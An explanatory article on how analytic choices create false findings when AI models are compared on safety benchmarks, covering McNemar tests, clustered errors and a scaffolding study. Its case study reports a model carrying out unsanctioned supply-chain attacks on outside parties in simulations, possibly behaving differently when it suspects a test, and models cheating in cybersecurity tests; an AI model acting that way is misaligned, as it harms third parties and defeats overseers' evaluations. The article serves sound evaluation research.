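# How choices of test and analysis create false findings when AI models are compared on safety benchmarks, and what limits them

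## What a safety comparison claims and how it can be false

A safety benchmark is a set of items (prompts, questions or staged tasks) that an evaluator gives an AI model to count how often it does something it should not, such as giving dangerous instructions or acting outside the limits of its assignment. A person or a program marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the share of items with unsafe answers is the model's unsafe rate. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and government institutes publish their own. Readers mostly want to use the rates to rank models, as in "model B is safer than model A."

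That ranking can be wrong because the benchmark measures the wrong thing. It can also be wrong for a statistical reason, which gets less attention. After collecting the models' answers, the evaluator decides how to score them, which items to keep, which statistical test to run and which comparison to put in the headline. A complete set of these decisions is an analytic path. If the path can depend on the results, evaluators will report differences that do not exist more often than their stated error rate allows, even if nobody cheats. Psychologists and statisticians worked this out in the early 2010s for experiments with students, but the reasoning applies to language models with little change.

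### One comparison and how far it reaches

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the models in 100 simulated scenarios, with no real systems within reach. Each scenario set a hard cybersecurity exercise with a permitted target, presented earlier attempts as failures, and gave the model a way to reach systems unrelated to the exercise. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted the runs in which the model took an attack on an outside party to its last stage.

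Astra did so in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3%. Five runs of each of 100 scenarios make 500 runs, and 146 out of 500 is exactly 29.2%. For Sol, 31 out of 500 would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%, so its denominator was probably a little under 500, presumably because some runs failed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later report on eight models, puts the rates at 32% and 7%, from three runs per scenario for Astra and five for Sol. The rates differ slightly between reports, but Astra's is much higher than Sol's in each.

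The comparison is hard to dispute as a record of those runs, but people want to know whether Astra would also misbehave more often in new scenarios of the same kind. That is a claim about a large population of possible scenarios, of which the benchmark is a sample. Statistics can help support it if the sampled scenarios fairly represent the rest. Ten of the 100 scenarios had produced the most misbehaviour from Astra in early testing, and on those ten it misbehaved in 26 of 50 runs. An evaluator who published only those ten would have reported correct numbers, but a misbehaviour rate nearly twice as high as on the full benchmark.

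Statistics can't justify extending the result beyond that population. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, so the systems it compared were not quite the products people use. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of its higher rate. The evaluation also covers only one narrow kind of misconduct. In its own safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests, which reverses AISI's ranking. Both rankings can be true because the test items differ. On its blog, AISI is suitably modest and claims only that Astra does this more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models, which is a much narrower claim than "Sol is safer than Astra".

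### What chance does to two percentages

Two models with the same underlying tendency to misbehave will rarely have equal unsafe rates on a benchmark, just as two people who each toss a coin 100 times rarely get the same number of heads. So a gap alone proves little until it is compared with the gaps chance could produce.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported figures from another AISI exercise, on cheating in cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, which would be 60 runs if it also had 475. If we treat every run as independent, the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the models did not differ, is about 0.5.

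An evaluator who wants a yes-or-no answer sets a significance level, usually 0.05, and calls a difference significant when the p-value falls below it. If the models don't actually differ, a valid test at the 0.05 level will still produce a significant result about 5% of the time. These results are false positives, and the significance level is the false positive rate the evaluator accepts.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of plausible sizes for the difference. By the definition in Krishnamachari's *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), if researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the cheating figures, the interval around the difference of 1.5 percentage points runs from about −3 to +6. It includes zero, so the data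 don't establish which model cheats more.

Astra and Sol differ by 22.9 points, and if all the runs were independent, the interval would be roughly 18 to 27 points. They are not quite independent, because five runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of treating such runs as independent pseudoreplication. His example is a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and claims a million observations, when the experiment has happened once. Counting each AISI scenario only once, which is about the most pessimistic reasonable assumption, widens the interval to about 13 to 33 points. That is still far from zero, so chance is not a serious explanation of the gap.

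Tests can also miss differences that exist. Power is the probability that a test finds a real difference of a given size. If two models have true unsafe rates of 10% and 7%, and each is tested on its own set of 200 items, the standard test at the 0.05 level has a power of about 19%. With 1,000 items each, power rises to about 67%. With 200 items each, the observed gap must be at least about 5.5 points to be significant, nearly double the true gap of 3 points, so any significant result exaggerates the difference.

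Low power also means that a finding significant at the 0.05 level can have much more than a 5% chance of being false, although the level is often read as that chance. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 comparisons on 200-item benchmarks, where half the pairs of models do not differ and half differ by those 3 points. The tests will produce about 25 false positives and 95 true ones, so about a fifth of the significant findings are false even if no evaluator makes a mistake.

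*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), which found that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo adds that these statistics may not be the correct ones. The other 84% give percentages with no stated error rate, so readers have to guess whether a gap is like the one between Astra and Sol or the one in the cheating figures. The review covers benchmarks in general, and the share for safety benchmarks could be somewhat higher or lower.

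### Many tests, p-hacking and forking paths

The error rates above rest on the assumption that the evaluator would have run the same test whatever the answers had looked like. Real analyses depart from this assumption in different ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose two models are compared on a benchmark with ten harm categories of equal size and do not differ in any of them. An evaluator who tests every category at the 0.05 level is doing multiple testing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. When the evaluator reports all ten results, readers can see how many tests there were and allow for it.

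In p-hacking, an evaluator tries one category, scoring rule or set of exclusions after another and reports only the version that gives the wanted result. If two models don't differ and the evaluator compares them on ten independent categories at a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, whether the paper reports all ten tests or only one. When it reports only the significant one, readers can't see that the other nine were run.

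An evaluator who would never search through ten tests for a significant result can still have the same false-positive rate, about 40%, when she runs only one. Suppose she plots both models' unsafe rates in all ten categories and sees that the gap is widest on questions about weapons. She thinks of a good reason why model B's training would have an effect there, tests only the weapons items, and truthfully reports one test. If the gap had been widest on the self-harm items, she would have tested those instead and found a good reason for that too. When the categories are of equal size and have similar base rates, the widest gap also has the smallest p-value, so picking it by eye has the same effect as running all ten tests and choosing the smallest p-value.

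Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013) named this situation in *The Garden of Forking Paths*. In their notation, y is the data, φ is the analyst's choices and T is the resulting test statistic. In a textbook test, the analyst computes T(y; φ), with φ settled before she sees y. In p-hacking, she computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. Under forking paths, she computes only one statistic, T(y; φ(y)), but her choices depend on the data. A p-value is calculated over all the data sets that might have turned up, so a correct calculation has to account for what she would have done with each of them. The standard formula assumes that she would have made the same choices every time.

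One of their examples is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem when it is set in health care rather than the military. The hypothesis sounds specific, but an effect found only among men, only among women, or only in the health-care version would support it, and each would be easy to explain. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and the claim "Model B is safer" is even less specific than the hypothesis in this example.

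Gelman and Loken came to regret the use of words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" to describe this problem, because the terms suggest a deliberate search. A researcher who knows she made no such search may conclude from this that her p-value is sound.

One objection is that accepting the argument means faulting nearly every analyst on evidence that cannot exist, since nobody records what an analyst would have done with different data. I think this objection is partly right.

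Forks in an analysis mean that its stated error rate no longer holds, but they don't show how far off the rate is or that any particular finding is false. AISI's study also had forks. The researchers classified the stages of an attack after the fact, by reading transcripts, and dividing it differently would have changed the percentages. That choice seems unlikely to have created a gap of 23 points, though it could plausibly create one of 3.

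The standard evidence on how much damage such freedom can do comes from *False-Positive Psychology*, by Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011). They simulated thousands of small experiments, starting from 20 observations per group, and drew all the groups from the same distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. They then allowed the simulated researcher some liberties of a kind psychologists routinely took. The table sets their results beside equivalents in a safety comparison, which are only rough analogies.

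| Liberty in the simulated experiment | Rough equivalent in a safety comparison | False positives at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcome measures, or average them | Choose between two scoring rules | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test is not significant | Write more items and test again | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect vary with it | Adjust for harm category, or let the gap vary with it | 11.7% |
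| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or keep them all | Drop one of three system prompts | 12.6% |
| All four together | All four together | 60.7% |

On its own, the worst of these liberties multiplies the error rate by about two and a half, but the four combined make a false finding more likely than not. Even at a stricter significance level of 0.01, the four combined gave false positives in 21.5% of the simulations. These figures come from tiny simulated experiments with bell-shaped data. A benchmark with hundreds of safe-or-unsafe scores would give different percentages, higher or lower depending on how many decisions are open and how strongly each one affects the result.

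Simmons and his colleagues also tried this on real people. They chose which measures and which adjustment to report and when to stop collecting data, and obtained a significant result (p = 0.04) that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students almost a year and a half younger.

### An invented benchmark of 400 items

A small invented case makes it possible to follow the effect of each choice by hand. An evaluator puts the same 400 items to two models, A and B. Model A gives an unsafe answer on 24 of them, an unsafe rate of 6%, and model B on 12, a rate of 3%. Because both models answered the same items, the evaluator can also sort the items by the pair of scores they received:

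| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| A safe | 6 | 370 | 376 |
| Total | 12 | 388 | 400 |

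## Listing the choices between a model's answer and a reported difference

That table starts from finished scores. To produce them, the evaluator had to pick the items, word them, collect the answers and decide what counts as unsafe, and a small change in one of these decisions can remove most of the gap. Suppose the scoring program could not read 10 of model A's answers, the evaluator cautiously counted them among the 24 unsafe ones, and model B answered those 10 items safely. Another careful evaluator would drop the 10 items because a garbled answer isn't dangerous. On the remaining 390 items, model A has an unsafe rate of 3.6% and model B of 3.1%, so the gap falls from 3 points to half a point.

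The table below lists the choices in the order they arise, with alternatives a reasonable evaluator might choose for each. A system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before every item. A scaffold is software around the model that, for instance, calls it several times or gives it tools. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer.

| Choice | A reasonable option | Another reasonable option | What it changes |
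|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and subset | Every item, to avoid picking favourites | Only items close to the intended use | The answers |
| Question format | Multiple choice, which a program can score exactly | Open-ended, which is closer to real use | The answers |
| System prompt and scaffold | The bare model, the same for everyone | The prompt and software that users will meet | The answers |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Temperature 0 and one run, for repeatability | Default temperature and several runs, to catch rare behaviour | The answers |
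| Refusals and unreadable answers | Count them as failures | Leave them out | The scores |
| Scoring rule | Keywords or an exact match | A model judge | The scores |
| Aggregation across benchmarks | Pool all answers, so large benchmarks count for more | Give each benchmark equal weight | The summary |
| Test | One that treats the two models' answers as separate samples | One that compares them item by item | The p-value and interval |
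| Comparison reported | The overall difference | The difference on the harm of most concern | What readers see |

The first six choices change the data. The model writes different answers under another format or prompt, and the same answers get different scores under another scoring rule. Aggregation changes only how the evaluator summarizes those scores, and the choice of test doesn't change them either. Statisticians can say which test suits a given set of scores, but they can't settle by statistics whether multiple-choice or open-ended questions measure bias better, so two competent evaluators can permanently disagree about that. It is also much easier to try several scoring rules than several prompts, because a new prompt means paying for new answers, while an evaluator can apply a new scoring rule to stored answers in minutes.

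### One model and three institutes

A small exercise in late 2024 shows how data choices can affect results when the model stays the same. The AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the outcome. The institutes wanted to learn about the testing procedure, so they used well-worn public benchmarks that they expected to be easy for the model.

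On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

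The American and British teams gave margins of error of about half a point, so the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States would have been statistically significant in a test on the original figures. The gap was in a sense real, but it had nothing to do with the model. If the two countries had tested different models, readers would have taken the same gap for a difference between the models.

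A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, to test whether a model makes up an answer. On a 100-point accuracy measure, the British team measured 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time tuning its prompt, while the others gave basic instructions. The difference was not due to a bug, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded only that the right amount of tuning depends on the purpose of the test.

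### The study that varied the choices on purpose

David Gringras, a doctor who was then studying public health at Harvard, started from the institutes' exercise. He writes in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) that in clinical research, three laboratories getting different results from the same blood sample would prompt an investigation. He was surprised that nobody in AI seemed alarmed.

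*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the fullest measurement so far of how much these choices matter on safety benchmarks. Gringras tested six models from early 2026 on 2,617 items from four benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench measures whether they refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

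Each model answered every item in four set-ups. In the first, it answered directly. In the second, called ReAct, it reasoned in a loop before answering. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the draft answer. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the software split the question into parts, and the model answered each part separately and then combined the results. The October 2026 revision analyses 60,112 scored answers and reports safe rates, so higher percentages are better.

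Gringras mainly compares set-ups, and finds that map-reduce lowered the overall safe rate by 7.3 points. Gringras also reports results for each model separately, so we can see how the same choices would affect a claim that one model is safer than another.

### Choices that change the answers

In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 items to five of the models in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended safe rate was 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test he included for contrast, open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower. Many published differences between models are smaller than these differences between formats.

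The sycophancy results show that the shift is far from constant, so it can distort a comparison between models. A constant shift would do little harm, because it would raise both models' scores equally.

| Model | Answers that resist the user's opinion, multiple choice | The same, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
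| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

On the same items, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points when the questions are multiple choice and trails it by 15 points when they are open-ended. An evaluator could defend either format, but the choice determines which model scores higher. Each percentage rests on 140 answers to 70 items, so the exact sizes of the leads are uncertain. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open-ended ones, so the difference between the two results combines the effect of the format with the effect of the scoring, as Gringras acknowledges.

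The choice of items can reverse the same ranking. On the main study's 500 sycophancy items, also in multiple choice, Opus led GPT-5.2 49.0% to 42.5%.

The October revision also made a large correction to one format effect. In March, Gringras reported a 16.2-point gap on BBQ, with 83.0% in multiple choice and 99.2% open-ended. The March version offered a plausible explanation, that multiple choice pushes models into naming a person when they would otherwise say they can't tell. But most of the gap disappeared in the revision, which raises the multiple-choice figure to 94.3% and leaves the open-ended figure unchanged, for a gap of 4.9 points. Both versions give 91.1% in multiple choice on the 28 items whose passage settles the answer, so the whole correction falls on the 32 ambiguous items, where the right answer is that the passage does not say. The number of answers did not change, so he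 presumably rescored the old ones.

Scaffolds can also change which model scores higher. With direct answers, Opus resists sycophancy more often than GPT-5.2, but under map-reduce Opus drops to 32.2% and GPT-5.2 rises to 45.8%. Part of the general drop in scores under map-reduce came from a change of format. Gringras traced a sample of the intermediate calls and found that the lettered answer options reached only 0–4% of the calls that worked on parts of a question. When he put the options back on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of the five models he retested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

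Wording alone can have a large effect. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.2 got 89.3% of 300 BBQ items right and Llama 4 got 93.0%. With an aggressive instruction to review the answer for bias, GPT-5.2 fell to 79.7% and Llama 4 to 87.7%. On items where the passage did give the answer, the six models replied that it did not 31.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% when asked directly. On TruthfulQA, an aggressive instruction to check for misconceptions raised all six models' scores by 1 to 12 points over the minimal instructions. An evaluator who adds a sensible-looking line about caution to the system prompt may therefore lower one model's score more than another's.

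Sampling settings are hard to equalise. The study used temperature 0 wherever it could, but GPT-5.2 does not accept that setting. The number of runs matters mainly because of how the evaluator combines their results. Suppose two models respond unsafely on 10% and 5% of runs, with independent runs and the same rate on every item. If the evaluator averages over five runs, the expected gap is 5 points. If she counts an item as unsafe when any of the five runs is unsafe, the expected rates are 41% and 23%, a gap of 18 points. Averaging suits a question about typical use, while counting any unsafe run suits a question about what a persistent attacker can get. Readers can't tell which method was used if the report gives only an "unsafe rate".

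### Choices that change the scores

The evaluator has to decide how to score answers that the software cannot read. Counting them as failures makes sense for a system in use, since a user who gets an unreadable answer has not had a safe one, while leaving them out makes sense for a claim about the model's attitudes. Gringras reports both scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and the difference is usually small. It matters when models are close or when one set-up produces more unreadable answers than another. With direct answers, Mistral leads DeepSeek by 71.6% to 71.3% if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but DeepSeek leads Mistral by 73.6% to 72.6% if they are left out. ReAct lowers Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and raises it by 0.6 if they are left out, because Gemini's unreadable answers rose from 1.0% to 3.4% in that set-up.

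Refusals raise a different problem, because whether a refusal is good depends on the request. If every refusal counts as safe, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The combined XSTest and OR-Bench set avoids this by including 375 prompts that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse, but its single score gives the harmless prompts three times the weight of the harmful ones. Under map-reduce, the score improved by about 7 points. GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of harmless prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which is a worse result for someone worried about dangerous answers.

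The scoring rule distorted the findings more than any other choice. For the refusal benchmark, Gringras's registered plan called for a model judge, but he first used a classifier that looked for telltale phrases, a common and cheap method. When he later used the judge, the two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 answers (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). He then compared five exploratory findings under both methods. Only one held up fully, a fall in wrongful refusals under map-reduce (15.3 points by keywords, 13.7 by the judge).

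The other four would have misled readers. Exact three-way agreement fell by 28.6 points when scored by keywords but did not change when scored by the judge. A 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline questions under keyword scoring became a 3.6-point rise under the judge. The measured rate at which intermediate calls leaked information was 39.3% by keywords and 4.4% by the judge. The keyword scores also suggested that the models had three distinct types of safety behaviour, but the judge's scores supported this only for clear-cut questions. Long explanations caused much of the trouble, since the keyword classifier tended to count a wordy refusal as partial compliance. A model judge also makes errors, so a difference between the methods does not show that the judge is right each time, but a finding that depends on the scoring method cannot yet be attributed to the models.

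Even exact matching needs a rule for which answer to count when a response mentions several. Llama 4 often writes out its reasoning and mentions several options before settling on one. Counting the last answer in its text instead of the first raised its BBQ score in one set-up from 76.7% to 93.0%, and hardly affected the other models' scores. An evaluator who counted the first answer would have reported Llama 4 as far more biased than the other models.

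Gringras also describes a bug in a side test of commercial scaffolds. The program looked for a single capital letter as the answer, and it read the pronoun "I" in sentences like "I can determine that" as option I. One scaffold produced long answers and another produced single letters, so the bug widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15. The bug was not visible in the statistics, and he found it by reading the raw answers beside their scores, which remains the best check on this part of the work.

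### Combining benchmarks, and a reliability that changed

An evaluator who wants one overall safety score per model can pool all answers or weight the benchmarks equally. Pooling gives TruthfulQA, with 817 items, more weight than the sycophancy benchmark, with 500. Both methods are defensible, but a prior question is whether the overall ranking would stay the same with different benchmarks.

Gringras measured this with a generalizability coefficient, G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error)). V(model) is the variance of the models' true long-run averages, and V(error) is the variance that comes from testing on these particular benchmarks and scaffolds instead of others like them. If G is near 1, the models would probably rank the same way on another set of benchmarks. The overall ranking carries no information beyond the benchmarks used if G is 0.

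The March version, based on 62,808 answers, reported a G of 0.000 and concluded that safety rankings reverse completely from one benchmark to the next. Gringras's project page gives the same figure. The October revision reports a G of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

The cause is a mistake in data collection. All of Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy answers had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras removed them. They account for 2,000 of the 2,696 answers that separate the two versions. The older model had resisted sycophancy on only 6.0% of items, the lowest rate of all, while the real Gemini 3 Pro had the highest safe rate on the remaining benchmarks. Mixing their answers made one model look both best and worst, which is the sort of pattern that pushes G towards zero. The calculation needs results for every model on every benchmark, so the removal also excluded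 Gemini 3 Pro, and the new figure describes five models.

A check in the revision supports this explanation. With the removed answers put back, the October calculation again gives 0.00, with an interval up to 0.75, as in March. The estimate therefore changed because of the exclusions, not because of a new formula. Two other reasonable ways to handle the missing cell give different estimates. Keeping all six models and using a method that works with a missing cell gives 0.37, and dropping the sycophancy benchmark for all models gives 0.58.

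All four intervals start at zero and end at 0.75 or higher. The March claim of complete reversal was therefore too strong even on its own data, since its interval included values that indicate fairly good reliability. The data support only the weaker conclusion that five or six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether an overall safety ranking means anything, and that nobody should base a decision to release a model on one. At the estimate of 0.251, the error variance is about three times the variance between models. Gringras projects that G would be only about 0.51 even with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

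### The same scores under many analyses

One choice in the study changed only the test. Gringras compared each of the three scaffolds with direct answers under 18 analytic paths, which makes 54 comparisons. His first version used a standard formula that ignores that the same items recur across models and set-ups. When he corrected for this, every estimate stayed the same, but 13 of the 54 comparisons went from not significant to significant, and none went the other way.

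The 18 paths combine three decisions: which benchmarks to include (all, all but sycophancy, or all but the refusal set), which models to include (all, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek), and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or drop them. Map-reduce lowered safety significantly on all 18, so choosing a different path among them would not have changed that finding. The median odds ratio was 0.62, meaning that the odds of a safe answer were 62% of the odds with direct answers, and the ratios ranged from 0.51 to 0.73.

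ReAct, by contrast, had a significant effect on 12 of the 18 paths, and on at least two of those it made the models safer. An analyst could have reported in good faith that ReAct harms safety, helps it or makes no difference. The results probably differ because of the refusal benchmark, where ReAct lowered scores by 5.2 points, while it changed scores on each of the other three benchmarks by less than a point.

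Even on a single path of analysis, researchers can choose which result to headline. With everything included, ReAct lowered the safe rate by 0.8 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as too small to matter. "ReAct reduces safety" and "ReAct is practically equivalent to direct use" are both correct reports of this result. Map-reduce raised sycophancy resistance by 0.4 points overall, but lowered it by 16.8 points for Opus and raised it by 18.8 for Llama 4. Someone writing a press release could lead with any of these three figures.

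A larger exploration covered 384 paths across nine decisions and five models. Map-reduce appears in 256 of them. It lowered safety in 249 of those, and the drop was statistically significant in 233 (91%). This is good evidence that the result does not depend on those nine decisions. But before he began, Gringras had listed 29 open decisions about scoring, the statistical model, the data, the cleaning of answers and the set-up. He had planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000 paths. If each of the 29 decisions had only two options, there would be more than 500 million paths. Comparing the paths he ran also could not reveal the faulty letter search or the wrong Gemini model, because an error in all the stored scores affects every path.

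### Departures from the plan, and other limits

Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis publicly before collecting data, which is rare in this field, and he reports failed predictions. He had expected, for example, that the critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, and they refused slightly fewer. He also departed from the plan in several places:

- He replaced the sycophancy items. Early data collection used questions about the models themselves, and he later switched to questions on which a user expresses a strong opinion. Sycophancy went on to produce the largest format effect and the sharpest disagreements between models.
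- He changed the main statistical model. The registered one gave each item its own baseline difficulty, but the software could not fit it, so he used a simpler regression with an allowance for repeated items. The March version says that the estimates agreed across the models he tried. According to the revision, he never fitted a matching version of the registered model, so nobody can compare them.
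- He added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models, and allowed the critic two rounds of revision where the plan had one.
- An error in the settings cut scaffolded answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), half the planned length.

None of these looks like a search for a better result, and the map-reduce effect is too large for them to explain, though smaller effects deserve more suspicion. The versions also contradict each other about the ReAct set-up, which had no tools according to the March version but had the three tools from the plan according to the October version.

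Gringras, the study's only author, built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and he discloses this conflict of interest. Without Opus's scores, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the effects of ReAct and the critic lose significance. Only a replication with an independent pipeline could remove Opus's influence on the prompts and scoring code.

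Some of the checks were also less independent than they first appeared. The March version stated that Opus never judged its own answers when it served as a second judge, but the revision reports 663 records in which it did. The March version also reported 18 tests of the format result, specified in advance, with no failures. The revision no longer claims that the scoring and evasion checks had pre-registered criteria, and it states that an Opus agent carried out the scoring audits without human confirmation.

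The benchmarks also limit the study. Three of the four are multiple choice, all four measure fairly mild problems, and none measures deception or help with weapons. Evaluations of those dangers often use open-ended scenarios already, so this gap between formats may not apply to them. Nobody has yet tested how much other such choices change their results.

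## Choosing a test that fits the data

The design of a comparison largely determines which statistical test to use. The choice depends on whether both models answered the same items, whether scores are binary (safe or unsafe) or graded, whether the items are unrelated or come in groups, and whether each model answered each item once or several times. The evaluator knows all of this before she sees any results, so she can choose the test in advance.

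| Design | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Same items, safe or unsafe, one run each | McNemar's test, with an interval for the paired difference |
| Same items, graded scores or several runs | One average score per item and model, then the paired difference |
| Same items, in groups such as variants of a template | The paired difference with a clustered standard error |
| Different items for each model | An unpaired comparison of two rates or two means |

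### Paired or unpaired

The two models got different scores on 24 of the invented benchmark's 400 items, which are called discordant items. Only A was unsafe on 18 of them (b = 18), and only B was unsafe on the other 6 (c = 6).

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, since the others don't favour either model. If the models have the same unsafe rate, each discordant item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test asks how often 24 fair tosses would split 18 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction:

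p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 0.023

C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 24. Many papers use an approximation instead. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for instance, gives the formula χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). The analyst compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In this example, χ² is 121/24, or 5.04, and p is 0.025.

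The exact test is conservative because counts come in whole numbers. With 24 discordant items, a split of 17 to 7 has a p-value of 0.064, so the test can reject only when the split is 18 to 6 or more uneven. When the models don't differ, this happens 2.3% of the time, less than half the 5% the evaluator accepted. The mid-p version is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a p-value of 0.015 for 18 to 6. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists it among the standard refinements for small discordant counts.

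McNemar's test gives no size for the difference. For that, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every item, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and gets differences dᵢ of 1, 0 or −1. Their average d̄ is the gap between the unsafe rates, here 0.03. The standard error, which measures how much this gap would vary from one sample of items to another, is:

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The standard error of the gap on the 400 items is 1.22 percentage points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 2.46, which corresponds to p = 0.014. The 95% interval (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points.

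An unpaired test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different items. Its standard error is √[pA(1 − pA)/n + pB(1 − pB)/n], or 1.46 points. The usual z-test, which pools the two rates to compute the standard error, gives p = 0.041 without a continuity correction and 0.061 with one, so an evaluator who wrongly uses an unpaired test can get a p-value on either side of 0.05.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same items. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so it is smaller when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.33, and pairing cuts the variance by 31% without any new data.

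*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, correctly calls an unpaired test on paired data both invalid and less powerful. Such a test is usually too cautious. With the example's level of overlap, the unpaired z-test would give false positives about 2% of the time at a nominal 5% level, and it would miss more real differences than a paired test.

Outsiders often cannot run a paired test, because developers publish failure rates without the scores on each item. If two models fail 6% and 3% of the same 400 items, the number of items both failed could be anywhere from 0 to 12. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.065 if there are no joint failures and 0.0005 if there are 12. If developers also published how many items each model alone failed, any reader could run the McNemar test.

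### Items that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the items are unrelated. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption, because their writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If model A fails on one variant where model B succeeds, the same will probably happen on the next variant, so the second failure adds little evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, the analyst adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

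SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within group (dᵢ − d̄) )² ]

Deviations that share a sign within a group add up and make the clustered standard error larger than the ordinary one, while unrelated deviations mostly cancel and leave the two close. On real scores from Anthropic models, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1 times the ordinary ones on the reading test RACE-H, 1.9 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3 times on DROP, another reading test. These ratios are for one model's score. They may be smaller for a difference between models, because pairing removes some of what the items in a group have in common.

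The design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance, gives a quick estimate of how much grouping matters. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose the 400 items are 80 templates with five variants each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The standard error rises from 1.22 to 1.63 points and the p-value from 0.014 to 0.066, and the interval now runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points. An evaluator who ignored this grouping would get false positives about 14% of the time.

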